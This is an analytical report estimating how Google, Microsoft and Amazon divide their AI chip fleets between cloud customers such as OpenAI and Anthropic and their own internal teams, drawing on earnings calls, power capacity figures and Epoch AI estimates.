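Different units could explain part of the conflict. If Google's "half" is a share of cost, and Cloud has most of the Nvidia chips, internal teams could have as much as 60% of the computing speed. A 40% share for DeepMind's training would then leave 20% of the fleet, or about 680,000 H100e, for other internal work. That would still be tight, but much less so. SemiAnalysis may also have counted some of the computing used to serve Gemini as DeepMind's, or overestimated the share used for training.

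Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figure only as a sign that DeepMind has a large part of the internal half, which seems reasonable.

### Anthropic's TPUs

The 1.11 million H100e of other cloud use must include Anthropic's use of Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips account for 52% of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts. By a rough calculation, the remaining 660 megawatts or so of TPUs and Nvidia chips would come to about 650,000 H100e, which is within the 1.11 million.

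Some of those were Amazon's Nvidia chips, so Anthropic's use of Google's fleet was probably below 650,000 H100e, or 19% of Google's running chips. At that upper limit, at least 460,000 H100e would have been left for Google's other customers, which included the trading firm Citadel Securities, Mercedes-Benz and various governments. The estimate for other cloud use is at least large enough to cover the customer that probably needed the most chips.

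In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google's TPUs to as many as one million chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. A million TPUv7s would have about two thirds of the computing speed of everything Google had running at the end of 2025. The agreement could push Cloud's share well above half if all the chips came from Google's own fleet, but the TPUs that Anthropic buys from Broadcom are not part of that fleet.

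### TPUs that leave the fleet

Google has started to sell TPUs as well. In February 2026, an analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about putting TPUs in other companies' data centers. He said only that the choice of chips made Google Cloud attractive. In March, Ashkenazi said Google could send TPUs to outside customers as well as to Cloud and its own teams. By October, according to 网易, Google was selling complete TPU systems for customers' own data centers and through partners, and it expected revenue from these sales to rise markedly in 2027.

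Chips that Google rents out count toward Cloud's share of the fleet, but chips it sells are excluded from both Cloud's total and the fleet's. Suppose Google gets 100 new TPUs, sells 20 and divides the other 80 evenly between Cloud and its own teams. Cloud's share of the new chips in the fleet is 50%, and Google's own teams have 40 chips. If Google sold 40 instead and divided the rest evenly, Cloud's share would still be 50%, but Google's own teams would have only 30.

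Google's published share probably leaves these sales out. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said on the October call that the parts and systems waiting for delivery are inventory for contracts customers have already signed. Google therefore doesn't record them as capital spending on its own infrastructure, and Ashkenazi gave the share in an answer about capital spending. Her phrase "our ML compute" also suggests that she meant chips Google keeps.

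TPU sales to other companies don't affect the estimate for the end of 2025, when Google still had all its TPUs. From 2026 on, an analyst who counts every TPU Broadcom ships as part of Google's fleet before applying the published share will credit Google's own teams with chips that other companies own. A sale can also deprive DeepMind of chips it might have used, if Broadcom cannot make enough for everyone.

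### Who gets chips first

In an interview on the *Big Technology Podcast*, published on October 20, 2026, Pichai said that DeepMind's research and frontier model development get priority for Google's computing. Google then plans for its other businesses, and Cloud's share depends on forecasts, signs of demand and existing commitments. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) quotes him as saying this means "forgoing short-term revenues". He didn't say how much revenue Google forgoes or how many chips research gets.

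SemiAnalysis had argued almost the opposite in August, saying that Cloud had won its contest with DeepMind for Google's computing capacity. Epoch AI noted in September that some observers thought Google had lost confidence in DeepMind during 2026.

The case for putting Cloud first is partly financial. Google can't rent out a TPU while using it to train Gemini, and customers want more chips than Google can supply. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* describes a view common among investors and corporate technology chiefs that smaller models are already good enough for most businesses, so Google should stop spending on frontier models and rent out its TPUs at high prices.

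In the same account, Pichai answers that a company at the frontier sees new abilities early and can prepare for them. It also uses its best model to build the next one, so a weaker model would hold back its successors. On the October 28 call, he said that the Chrome, advertising and search teams were delivering 35% more code with 30% fewer errors since they had begun using Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released that month. If he is right, the chips DeepMind uses for research also benefit the businesses that compete with it for chips, and the net cost to Google is less than the rent it gives up.

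The two accounts imply different outcomes in a shortage. Suppose Google plans for 100 chips, 50 of them for Cloud, but only 90 arrive. If Cloud takes the whole loss, it gets 40 of the 90, or 44%. If Google's own teams take it, Cloud gets 50, or 56%. DeepMind's research could still be safe in that case if Search, advertising and Google's other products gave up the ten chips.

Pichai's rule covers only part of the computing that Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. It gives priority to research and the development of frontier models, not to serving finished models to customers. So in a shortage, Gemini's paying customers could get less computing than they need, as could companies that rent chips. Argon's release offers some support for this reading. According to Pichai, limited computing capacity held back its use even as developers adopted it 3.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.

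Google has been short of chips. Pichai said in February that he expected shortages throughout 2026, and Ashkenazi said in March that Cloud had ended several quarters in a row with more demand than it could meet. Google also leased computing capacity from other companies to help some of its customers, according to EconoTimes, and its agreement with SpaceX adds more from October. NetEase reports that greater use of outside capacity will reduce Cloud's profit margins in the fourth quarter.

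This fits Pichai's account fairly well. If Cloud could take chips from DeepMind whenever it needed them, Google would have less reason to pay another company for capacity. But Google is hardly neglecting its cloud customers if it leases expensive chips for them, and it may have done so because it had already promised the capacity. At the end of September, Cloud's backlog was $561 billion, and Google expected to turn slightly more than 55% of it into revenue within 24 months. That is about $155 billion a year, compared with the $123 billion a year that Cloud was bringing in. The backlog covers more than AI chips, but a rule about who comes first doesn't apply to any capacity already under contract.

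Pichai also said today's supply reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that Google plans two to three years ahead. If Cloud did win an argument in 2026, the result would appear in new data centers mainly in 2028 or later, though Google could reassign existing TPUs sooner. Ashkenazi's February forecast came too early to show who was right.

Google's next published share could be evidence, but only together with the growth of the fleet. Suppose Cloud's share rises from *C* to *C*′ while the fleet grows by a factor of *g*. The number of chips left for internal use still rises as long as:

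*g* × (1 − *C*′) > 1 − *C*

If Cloud's share rose from 50% to 60%, Google's own teams would still have more chips than before if the fleet grew by more than 25%. If the fleet doubled, they would have 60% more. DeepMind could have priority for every chip and still end up with a smaller share because Google was adding chips faster than its researchers asked for them. A rise in Cloud's share would count against Pichai only if DeepMind was asking for chips at the time and not getting them.

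## How Microsoft divides its fleet

Unlike Google, Microsoft doesn't publish what share of its fleet goes to its cloud business, though its executives discuss their priorities for it with investors. Subtracting customers' estimated use from the AI chips Microsoft had running at the end of 2025 suggests that it kept about 40% of them for its own work, but the figure could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 60%.

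### The claims on Microsoft's chips

OpenAI, the biggest customer, rents chips through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for its own research, training and products. Azure's other AI customers also rent chips, or pay to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft through a service called Foundry. Foundry had 100,000 customers by July 2026, according to Microsoft's transcript of that month's earnings call (Microsoft, 2026).

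Microsoft's own products also need chips, above all its Copilot assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word and Excel, and GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code. Microsoft's researchers use chips to develop the company's own models, called MAI. Bing and LinkedIn presumably use some to rank advertisements and recommendations.

The number of Copilot users is a poor guide to how many chips Copilot needs. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot doubled from 15 million in January 2026 to over 30 million in July, and the average user was having nearly twice as many conversations as a year earlier. But chief executive Satya Nadella said Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. If each conversation still took the same amount of work, about the same number of chips could have served all the extra use. The average conversation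 probably took more work, because Copilot now also carries out long, multi-step tasks.

### What Amy Hood said in January 2026

On the January 28 call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked chief financial officer Amy Hood about the return on Microsoft's capital spending. The company had spent $37.5 billion that quarter, about two thirds of it on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Azure's revenue had grown 39%, which disappointed investors.

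Hood answered that Microsoft first covers the growing use of its Copilots, then invests in research and product development, and gives Azure the rest. She added that if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, "the KPI would have been over 40," according to the transcript from Microsoft (2026). The KPI is Azure's percentage growth rate. Fortune (2026) reported this as growth "well above" 39%, which is stronger than what she said.

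The remark confirms that some new GPUs went to Microsoft's own teams. It also allows a rough calculation of how many:

chips kept = (growth if all went to Azure − actual growth) × revenue a year earlier ÷ (price per H100e-hour × hours in a quarter)

Microsoft didn't publish Azure's quarterly revenue at the time, but it has since. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) covers the September 2026 quarter, and its figures imply revenue of $22.4 billion a year earlier. Azure therefore probably brought in $24–25 billion in the December 2025 quarter and about $17.6 billion in the December 2024 quarter. A reasonable price is $1.70 per H100e-hour, about what OpenAI seems to have been paying. If Microsoft's running fleet grew as fast as the world's, which tripled in 2025, it gained about 1.2 million H100e in those two quarters.

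| Azure's growth with all the new GPUs | Chips kept, H100e | Share of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47,000 | 4% |
| 45% | 284,000 | 24% |
| 50% | 520,000 | 44% |

The second and third rows are compatible with "over 40", and the first nearly is. The table assumes that the new chips ran for the whole quarter. Many would have started partway through and earned less, so Microsoft could have kept about a third more chips than the table shows for the same growth. Hood also didn't say whether she was comparing with Azure's reported 39% growth or the 38% after adjusting for exchange rates.

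So the remark implies a low minimum for Microsoft's share of the new chips, but no useful maximum. It also covers only chips installed over two quarters, and it doesn't separate OpenAI from Azure's other customers, because OpenAI's rentals count as Azure revenue.

Hood's order of priorities can apply only to the chips Microsoft hasn't already promised to customers. Asked on the same call whether customers would use the servers for long enough to pay for them, she said that Microsoft had already contracted out many of the GPUs it was buying for most of their useful life, and for all of it with some of its largest customers. Microsoft can't give those chips to Copilot first, so Azure's "remainder" may still be the largest part of the total.

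In October 2025, Nadella said Microsoft had turned away some cloud business because the demand was too concentrated in one kind of service. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes him: "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability". In January he said that Microsoft didn't want to "maximize just one business of ours" while chips were scarce.

### The July and October calls

In July, Hood again gave no figure for the split. Azure's growth had risen to 43%, which she attributed partly to getting more work out of existing CPUs and GPUs and partly to installing new equipment sooner. Customers quickly bought the extra capacity. She also named research computing as one reason for a 10% rise in operating expenses, so Microsoft's own use and its customers' use both seem to have been growing.

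She also attributed Azure's strong quarter to heavier use of GitHub Copilot, which began charging by usage in June, so Azure's revenue included at least some of GitHub Copilot's. In October, Microsoft instead credited GitHub Copilot with improving the results of its Microsoft 365 business cloud, according to AlphaSense's call summary, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. An analyst who equates cloud use with Azure revenue would have reclassified the chips running GitHub Copilot from cloud use to internal use over the summer, even though they were doing the same work.

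The October call contained the clearest sign of a shift toward customers. Foundry's revenue had more than tripled in a year, which Microsoft attributed to a more efficient GPU fleet, higher revenue per token, and additional capacity allocated to customers. Azure grew by 48%, even though other companies were late delivering GPUs that Microsoft had arranged to lease. Microsoft didn't say whether the additional capacity came from its own teams or from new installations. Its fleet is growing fast enough that customers could get many more chips without Microsoft's teams losing any.

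### OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e

Hood's remarks allow a wide range of estimates for the share, so a narrower one has to start with OpenAI, whose computing is better documented than that of any other large customer. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

To convert this into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents on long contracts and keeps its older chips as it adds new ones. The chips added each year should then roughly match the mix Nvidia was selling that year, after a delay of about one quarter for installation. Epoch AI counts about 1,450 watts per H100, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 provides about 75% more computing speed per watt, so the estimate depends on how many GB200s OpenAI had by December.

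The model also allows for rounding in OpenAI's figures and a 10% chance that they refer to facility power. Its median is 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. If OpenAI's figures do refer to facility power, the total would be just over 1 million, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

OpenAI's cloud spending provides a second estimate. Its reported spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If growth was steady, the annual rate had reached about $24 billion by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides its own estimate of that rate by prices at the time and gets 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year, 1.64 million H100e works out to about $1.70 per H100e per hour.

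The two medians differ by only 6%, though one is based on OpenAI's own power figures and the other on press reports of its spending. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI published its capacity for the exact date, whereas a year's spending is weak evidence about the final month.

### How much of it ran on Microsoft's chips

Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million H100e at the same date, if it accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, that percentage comes mainly from analysts' estimates for 2024. Omdia, for instance, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) that year, more than twice as many as any other American hyperscaler. Epoch AI gets a lower share for 2025, about 18%, from Microsoft's capital spending. If Microsoft acquired two thirds of its fleet in 2025, the same fraction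 as the world as a whole, using 18% for that year would reduce the total to about 3.2 million.

Some of these chips weren't running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of the world's AI computing power was in operation at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, and about 60% if it took two. At those rates, Microsoft would have had 2.8 million or 2.1 million H100e running. Its share could have been higher than 80%. Microsoft planned to expand its AI capacity by 80% in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), and at that growth rate a one-quarter delay would leave 86% running. Microsoft also said in July that it had nearly halved the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use in its largest regions over the previous year.

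If OpenAI had rented everything from Microsoft, it would have used the following shares of Microsoft's fleet.

| OpenAI's total, H100e | Share of 3.5 million owned | Share of 2.8 million running |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million (low end) | 36% | 45% |
| 1.64 million (from spending) | 47% | 59% |
| 1.74 million (from power) | 50% | 62% |
| 2.19 million (high end) | 63% | 78% |

The last column is the relevant one because all of the capacity OpenAI reported was presumably in use. By the median estimates, OpenAI used at most about 62% of Microsoft's running chips. If only 2.1 million H100e were running and OpenAI's capacity was at the top of its range, this upper limit would be above 100% and therefore useless.

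OpenAI also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much came from each supplier, but Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI gives a rough indication of Microsoft's part. That revenue was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year from July 2025 to June 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German report produced partly with AI. Microsoft's own figures are consistent with that order of magnitude. Hood said in July that nearly 90% of the year's $214 billion in cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier labs, which leaves a little over $21 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and any others.

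The midpoint of that fiscal year is the end of December 2025, when Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was running at about $24 billion a year. OpenAI's whole cloud bill was running at about the same rate, even though it also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's includes its share of OpenAI's revenue as well as payment for computing, and some of that computing is storage and ordinary processors. But even if a third of the money had nothing to do with AI chips, Microsoft would still have been supplying around two thirds of what OpenAI rented.

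It is reasonable to assume that OpenAI ran 70% of its computing on Microsoft's chips, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 50% to 90%. At 70%, OpenAI used 1.2 million H100e, or 44% of Microsoft's running fleet.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's own chips may be lower still, because Microsoft leases some chips from neoclouds and may rent those to OpenAI. Suppose Microsoft was leasing 200,000 H100e (an invented number) and OpenAI used all of them. OpenAI would then have used 1.0 million H100e of Microsoft's own chips, or 36% of those running. An analyst could instead count the leased chips as part of Microsoft's fleet, since Microsoft decides who gets them, which would put OpenAI's share at 41%.

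### A range for the internal share

The share used by Azure's other AI customers also needs subtracting, but there is less evidence on it. Microsoft's AI business had reached revenue of $37 billion a year by the March 2026 quarter, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). An analysis of Microsoft's filings attributes around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI, according to Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026). If so, everyone else was paying about $11 billion a year.

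If the whole $11 billion had been rent at $1.70 per H100e-hour, it would have paid for about 750,000 H100e. The actual number was probably lower, because that revenue presumably includes Copilot subscriptions and because companies usually charge more for a model's answers than the chips would rent for. It was also lower at the end of December than in March. A fair guess seems to be 500,000 H100e, give or take 250,000.

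| | H100e (range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Microsoft owned | 3.5 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Of these, running | 2.8 million (2.1–3.2 million) | assumed installation time |
| OpenAI's total computing | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | OpenAI's disclosed power |
| Part of it on Microsoft's chips | 1.2 million (50–90% of the total) | assumption guided by revenue |
| Other cloud customers | 0.5 million (0.25–0.75 million) | inferred from AI revenue |
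| **Left for Microsoft** | **1.1 million, or 39% of running chips** | subtraction |

OpenAI's power capacity is the only number in the table that a company has disclosed. If the errors are independent, the 39% has a margin of about 23 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 15% to 60%. That range leaves out any error in the size of the fleet. As a share of all the chips Microsoft owned, including those it hadn't yet installed, the result would be about 51%.

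Google's internal share of 50% is well inside this range, so the evidence doesn't show that Microsoft keeps less of its fleet than Google does. It is fairly likely, though, that OpenAI alone used a larger share of Microsoft's running chips than Anthropic used of Google's, which was at most 19%. OpenAI's share could be that low only if less than half of its computing ran on Microsoft's chips or several other estimates were wrong in the same direction.

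### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's chips

The 39% figure is based on the revenue test, which counts Copilot as internal use and models sold through Azure as cloud use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for both purposes. Nadella has called the inference behind the Copilots one of Microsoft's highest-volume workloads, and businesses also buy access to the same models directly through Azure.

Epoch AI's high estimate for all of this hosting is 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, which would be 435,000 H100e, or 16% of Microsoft's running chips.

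It is unknown how Microsoft divides this hosting between its own products and Azure customers. If the split were even, each part would be about 8% of the running fleet. Under the control test, the Azure part would also count as internal, because Microsoft decides which chips run those models, and the internal share would rise from 39% to 46%. Under the model test, none of the hosting would count as internal, because it doesn't improve Microsoft's own models, and the share would fall to 31%. With the upper bound of 50% that Epoch AI gave in May 2026, the internal share would be 54% under the control test and 23% under the model test.

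This assumes that OpenAI's models are the only outside ones on Microsoft's chips. The Copilots also use Claude, and Foundry sells many other companies' models, so the results of the control and model tests could differ even more.

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts probably don't include this hosting. If they did, OpenAI's own rentals would come to only about 1.39 million H100e. The chips subtracted in the table as OpenAI's rentals would then include some of Copilot's, and Microsoft's internal share would be higher than 39%.

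Microsoft has begun to replace some of these models with its own. Nadella said in July that a new security system sends 90% of its tasks to a small MAI model and 10% to a frontier model. GitHub Copilot and Excel also use an MAI coding model for routine work. Each switch raises Microsoft's share under the model test, but it can reduce the number of chips Microsoft needs. According to Nadella, Microsoft's own voice model cut GPU costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, its business software, and its own image model cut them by up to 84% in PowerPoint. Microsoft can use the freed GPUs for research or rent them out.

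### OpenAI's share of the backlog

Several published percentages describe how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI, but none is a share of chips. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the September 2026 quarter, or about 11%. That equals 30% of Azure's revenue, although some of the $10 billion may not be Azure revenue. Both figures probably understate OpenAI's share of the fleet, because most of Microsoft's other revenue comes from products that need few or no AI chips.

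OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog is the figure that has worried investors most. In January, Hood said that OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or about $281 billion, of the $625 billion in commercial contracts that Microsoft had yet to fulfill. Most of this came from OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services, made when the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025.

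By July the backlog was $678 billion, and customers other than frontier labs accounted for all the growth since the previous quarter. Microsoft didn't update OpenAI's share, but the backlog had grown by 84% in a year, or 25% excluding OpenAI. Those rates imply that OpenAI's share was at least 32%, and probably closer to 40% because OpenAI already had some contracts a year earlier. The backlog was almost unchanged in October, at $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

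A share of the backlog is a share of future sales, including Office subscriptions as well as computing. It excludes the chips Microsoft keeps, because Microsoft doesn't sign contracts with its own research teams. If Microsoft delivered OpenAI's $281 billion evenly over six years, the period over which it writes off its servers, it would earn about $47 billion a year. OpenAI was already bringing in $40 billion a year by September 2026. At that pace, OpenAI's share of the fleet wouldn't have to rise, because Microsoft expects to double its total capacity in two years.

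### The chips behind Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has disclosed little about how much computing its model developers use. When it announced MAI-1-preview, an early in-house language model, in August 2025, it said it had trained the model on about 15,000 H100s. That is about half a percent of the H100e it had running at the end of 2025. A company's research computing can be many times larger than one training run, as it is at OpenAI, so this is only a minimum for the share Microsoft's developers use.

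By July 2026, Microsoft had announced more than a dozen further models, including MAI Thinking 1, its first model designed to reason through a problem before answering. Nadella gave performance figures for several of them but didn't say how many chips Microsoft had used to train them. He said the MAI models run on Maia 200, an accelerator Microsoft designed and first used in January 2026. That month, he had said Maia 200 would start out running models and generating artificial training data for the company's superintelligence team. The same chips also run OpenAI's models, so an analyst can't count every Maia chip as part of Microsoft's work on its own models.

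Epoch AI's estimates of computing use cover five developers, not including Microsoft. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of Microsoft's internal frontier work, which could be "quite compute-rich" given the company's size.

Microsoft's accounts suggest a rough limit on how fast that work was growing. Operating expenses, which include the cost of research computing, were about $17 billion in the December 2025 quarter, about $0.8 billion more than a year earlier. Hood attributed the increase to research computing, AI staff and write-downs in the gaming business. If the whole increase had gone to computing at $1 per H100e-hour, it would have paid for about 370,000 additional H100e. The actual number was probably smaller, unless Microsoft also cut other expenses and spent the savings on chips.

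This makes the 1.1 million H100e left over for Microsoft look somewhat high. Even if every chip that hosted OpenAI's models served Copilot, those chips and the 370,000 for research would total about 800,000. The other 300,000 would have to cover Bing, LinkedIn, the research computing Microsoft already had in 2024, and Copilot's use of other models. That is possible, but some of those chips may well be used by Azure customers missing from the estimate.

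Microsoft may not need the largest research fleet to meet its goals. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft said in October that it wants its MAI models to nearly match each leading model three to six months after that model's release, while spending far less on training.

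## How Amazon divides its fleet

Amazon doesn't publish how it divides its AI chips between its own work and Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Its largest known AI customer, Anthropic, was probably using about a third of the chips Amazon had running at the end of 2025. Amazon's own teams may have had about 30%. The evidence for that estimate is weaker than for Microsoft, and the share could be anywhere from about 5% to 55%.

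### Anthropic's fleet

Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, if the memo in which OpenAI described its rival to investors was right. Epoch AI can't convert this power into chips from Nvidia's sales alone, as it does for OpenAI, because Anthropic rented Trainium chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI treats the GPUs and TPUs as one group, because they have nearly the same speed per watt, and assumes that all the Trainium chips were Trainium2s, which have less:

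H100e = *P* × (754 × *s* + 977 × (1 − *s*))

*P* is Anthropic's IT power in megawatts, and *s* is the fraction of it that went to Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's medians are 1,377 megawatts for *P* and 52% for *s*, which give 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 million to 1.72 million.

Epoch AI puts *s* between 35% and 70%. The choice has little effect on Anthropic's total, which falls only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e as *s* rises from 20% to 80%, but it matters much more for Amazon. At 35% of 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic would have been using about 370,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, and at 70%, about 740,000.

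Anthropic's cloud spending gives some support for the total of 1.19 million H100e. The company reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from this spending that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. If its fleet then grew at a steady percentage rate to 1.19 million, it averaged about 560,000 over the year, and $6.8 billion works out to $1.38 per H100e-hour. OpenAI seems to have been paying about $1.70, but a lower price is plausible for Anthropic because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's.

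### Project Rainier

Much of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was in Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon is building to supply Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the largest campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) and more than 600 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2025. According to many press reports, Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, so Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was its only user, or nearly so.

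Amazon also had about 200,000 H100e at a site in Mississippi. At least one industry analyst assigns these chips to Anthropic too. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was probably the only customer there, but is less sure than it is about the other site. It estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the two sites.

This is more than Anthropic's published commitment would suggest. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts that commitment at 500,000 Trainium chips, or about 330,000 H100e if they were all Trainium2s.

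Amazon owns the chips at Rainier, but Anthropic decides how they are used. Anthropic can presumably move them from training a new Claude model to answering customers' questions without asking Amazon. To give them to its own researchers, Amazon would need Anthropic's agreement or a way out of the contract. Under the control test, Rainier counts as cloud use, even if no other customer ever rents a chip there.

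Anthropic can't easily get out of its commitment to Amazon either. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that under an agreement signed in April 2026, Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference. But the minimum is set in dollars rather than chips, so if Anthropic wanted fewer chips at Rainier, Amazon could in principle use them for other work and still collect the money.

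### Two percentages for one customer

Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts each, they would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts was Trainium2, then Anthropic's share of this capacity was:

0.7 ÷ 1.2 = 58%

Yet the 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the two campuses were only 20–28% of the roughly 2.5 million H100e that Amazon owned.

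The percentages differ mainly because Trainium2 is only part of Amazon's fleet. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips come to about 0.92 million H100e, a little over a third of the 2.5 million H100e that Amazon owned. Nvidia chips made up most of the remaining 1.6 million or so H100e, and Anthropic probably used few of them. Anthropic's 0.7 gigawatts of Trainium2 chips come to about 530,000 H100e, which is 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity but only 21% of the total it owned. That total also includes chips that Amazon had not yet installed.

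If Anthropic used everything at both campuses, its share of the Trainium2 chips would rise to about 73%. Trainium2 would then account for about 63% of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

Amazon's internal share can't be calculated from either percentage. The 42% of Trainium2 capacity that Anthropic wasn't using served both Amazon's own teams and other AWS customers. The 72–80% of the owned fleet outside the two campuses included chips that weren't running yet, any Nvidia chips that Anthropic rented, and nearly everything that other AWS customers were using.

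### A rough internal share

To estimate the internal share, we first need to know how many chips Amazon had running. If about 80% of its chips were running, as Epoch AI estimates for the world when installation takes three months, Amazon had 2.0 million H100e in operation. Trainium2 chips would account for about 0.9 million of that and Nvidia chips for most of the rest. This fits Epoch AI's assumption that Amazon and Google bought similar shares of Nvidia's output in 2025, since Google owned 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips, and 80% of that is about 1.0 million.

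AWS's power figures can't replace this estimate, because much of that power must be for ordinary servers, cooling or chips that had not yet arrived. AWS added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the year to September 2025, according to Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's remarks in Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*, but all the AI chips in the estimate would draw only about 2.3 gigawatts.

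Besides its Trainium2 chips, Anthropic had about 650,000 H100e, most of it presumably TPUs at Google. Perhaps 100,000 H100e of this was Nvidia chips at Amazon, though the figure could have been anywhere from zero to 300,000. Adding that 100,000 to the 600,000 H100e at the two campuses would give Anthropic 35% of Amazon's running chips.

Jassy has given one clue to how much AWS's other AI customers use. He said in October 2026 that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, as Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. Anthropic, by contrast, put about 80% of its computing spending into research and development in the first half of the year. Suppose it divided its spending on AWS the same way and accounted for a share *a* of AWS's AI revenue. Even if every other customer did nothing but inference, the inference share could be at most:

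1 − 0.8 × *a*

For this to be more than half, *a* has to be below 62.5%, so other customers must bring in at least 37.5% of the revenue. If "well over half" means 60%, they must bring in at least 50%. If every customer paid the same for each H100e, other customers would have been using at least 0.4 million H100e with a 37.5% share of revenue, or at least 0.7 million with a 50% share, compared with Anthropic's 0.7 million.

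This calculation applies a remark about 2026 to chips running in 2025. Other customers may also use fewer chips than their share of revenue implies, because hosted models usually bring in more revenue per chip than rentals. A fair guess is 0.7 million H100e, give or take 0.3 million.

| | H100e (range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Amazon owned | 2.5 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Of these, running | 2.0 million (1.5–2.2 million) | assumed installation time |
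| Anthropic's Trainium chips | 0.6 million (0.5–0.7 million) | Epoch AI's estimate for two campuses |
| Anthropic's Nvidia chips at Amazon | 0.1 million (0–0.3 million) | guess |
| Other AWS customers | 0.7 million (0.4–1.0 million) | guess guided by revenue |
| **Left for Amazon** | **0.6 million, or 30% of running chips** | subtraction |

Amazon has disclosed none of these numbers. If the errors are independent, the remainder could be between about 0.1 million and 1.1 million H100e. The share would be 44% if it were calculated from the whole owned fleet, including the 0.5 million H100e that weren't running.

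Subtraction works better in one respect for Amazon than for Microsoft or Google, which have leased outside capacity to serve some of their customers. Jassy said that AWS owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods, and that relying on neoclouds instead lowers a cloud provider's operating margin by about 35 percentage points. AWS's customers are therefore more likely to be using chips that belong to Amazon.

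### What Amazon does with its own chips

Amazon develops the Nova family of models, uses AI in its shops and warehouses, and sells Nova and other companies' models through AWS. Training Nova is internal use under all three tests. A customer's use of Nova through AWS is cloud use under the revenue test but internal use under the model test.

AWS also sells Nova Forge, a service that lets customers mix their own data with Nova's training data to make a customized model. This work is harder to classify because the customer pays for it, but the result is a version of Amazon's model.

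Epoch AI says it knows as little about the scale of Amazon's frontier work as it does about Microsoft's. Slightly more information is available about Amazon's use of AI in retail. According to S&P Global, Jassy said that customers who use Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Millward reports that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to October 2026, and that interactions rose nearly sixfold.

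Even that many customers may not need many chips. If each had 100 interactions a year and each interaction took 5,000 tokens (both numbers are invented), they would use about 380 million tokens a minute. That is less than 4% of the 10 billion a minute that Google was processing at the end of 2025 for customers connected directly to its models. Google used roughly 600,000 H100e to sell its models to businesses. At the same number of tokens per chip, Amazon would need about 23,000 H100e, or 1% of its running fleet.

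Advertising may need more chips. Amazon's advertising revenue was $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and grew 26% over the following year, according to Fortune (2026). At $15.7 billion a quarter, the business was a little under a third as large as Meta's, which brings in more than $200 billion a year. Meta was using about 830,000 H100e for its recommenders and other core work at the end of 2025. If Amazon used as many chips per dollar of advertising revenue, it would have needed about 260,000 H100e, or 13% of its running fleet. It could well have needed far fewer, because Meta's systems also choose the posts and videos in people's feeds.

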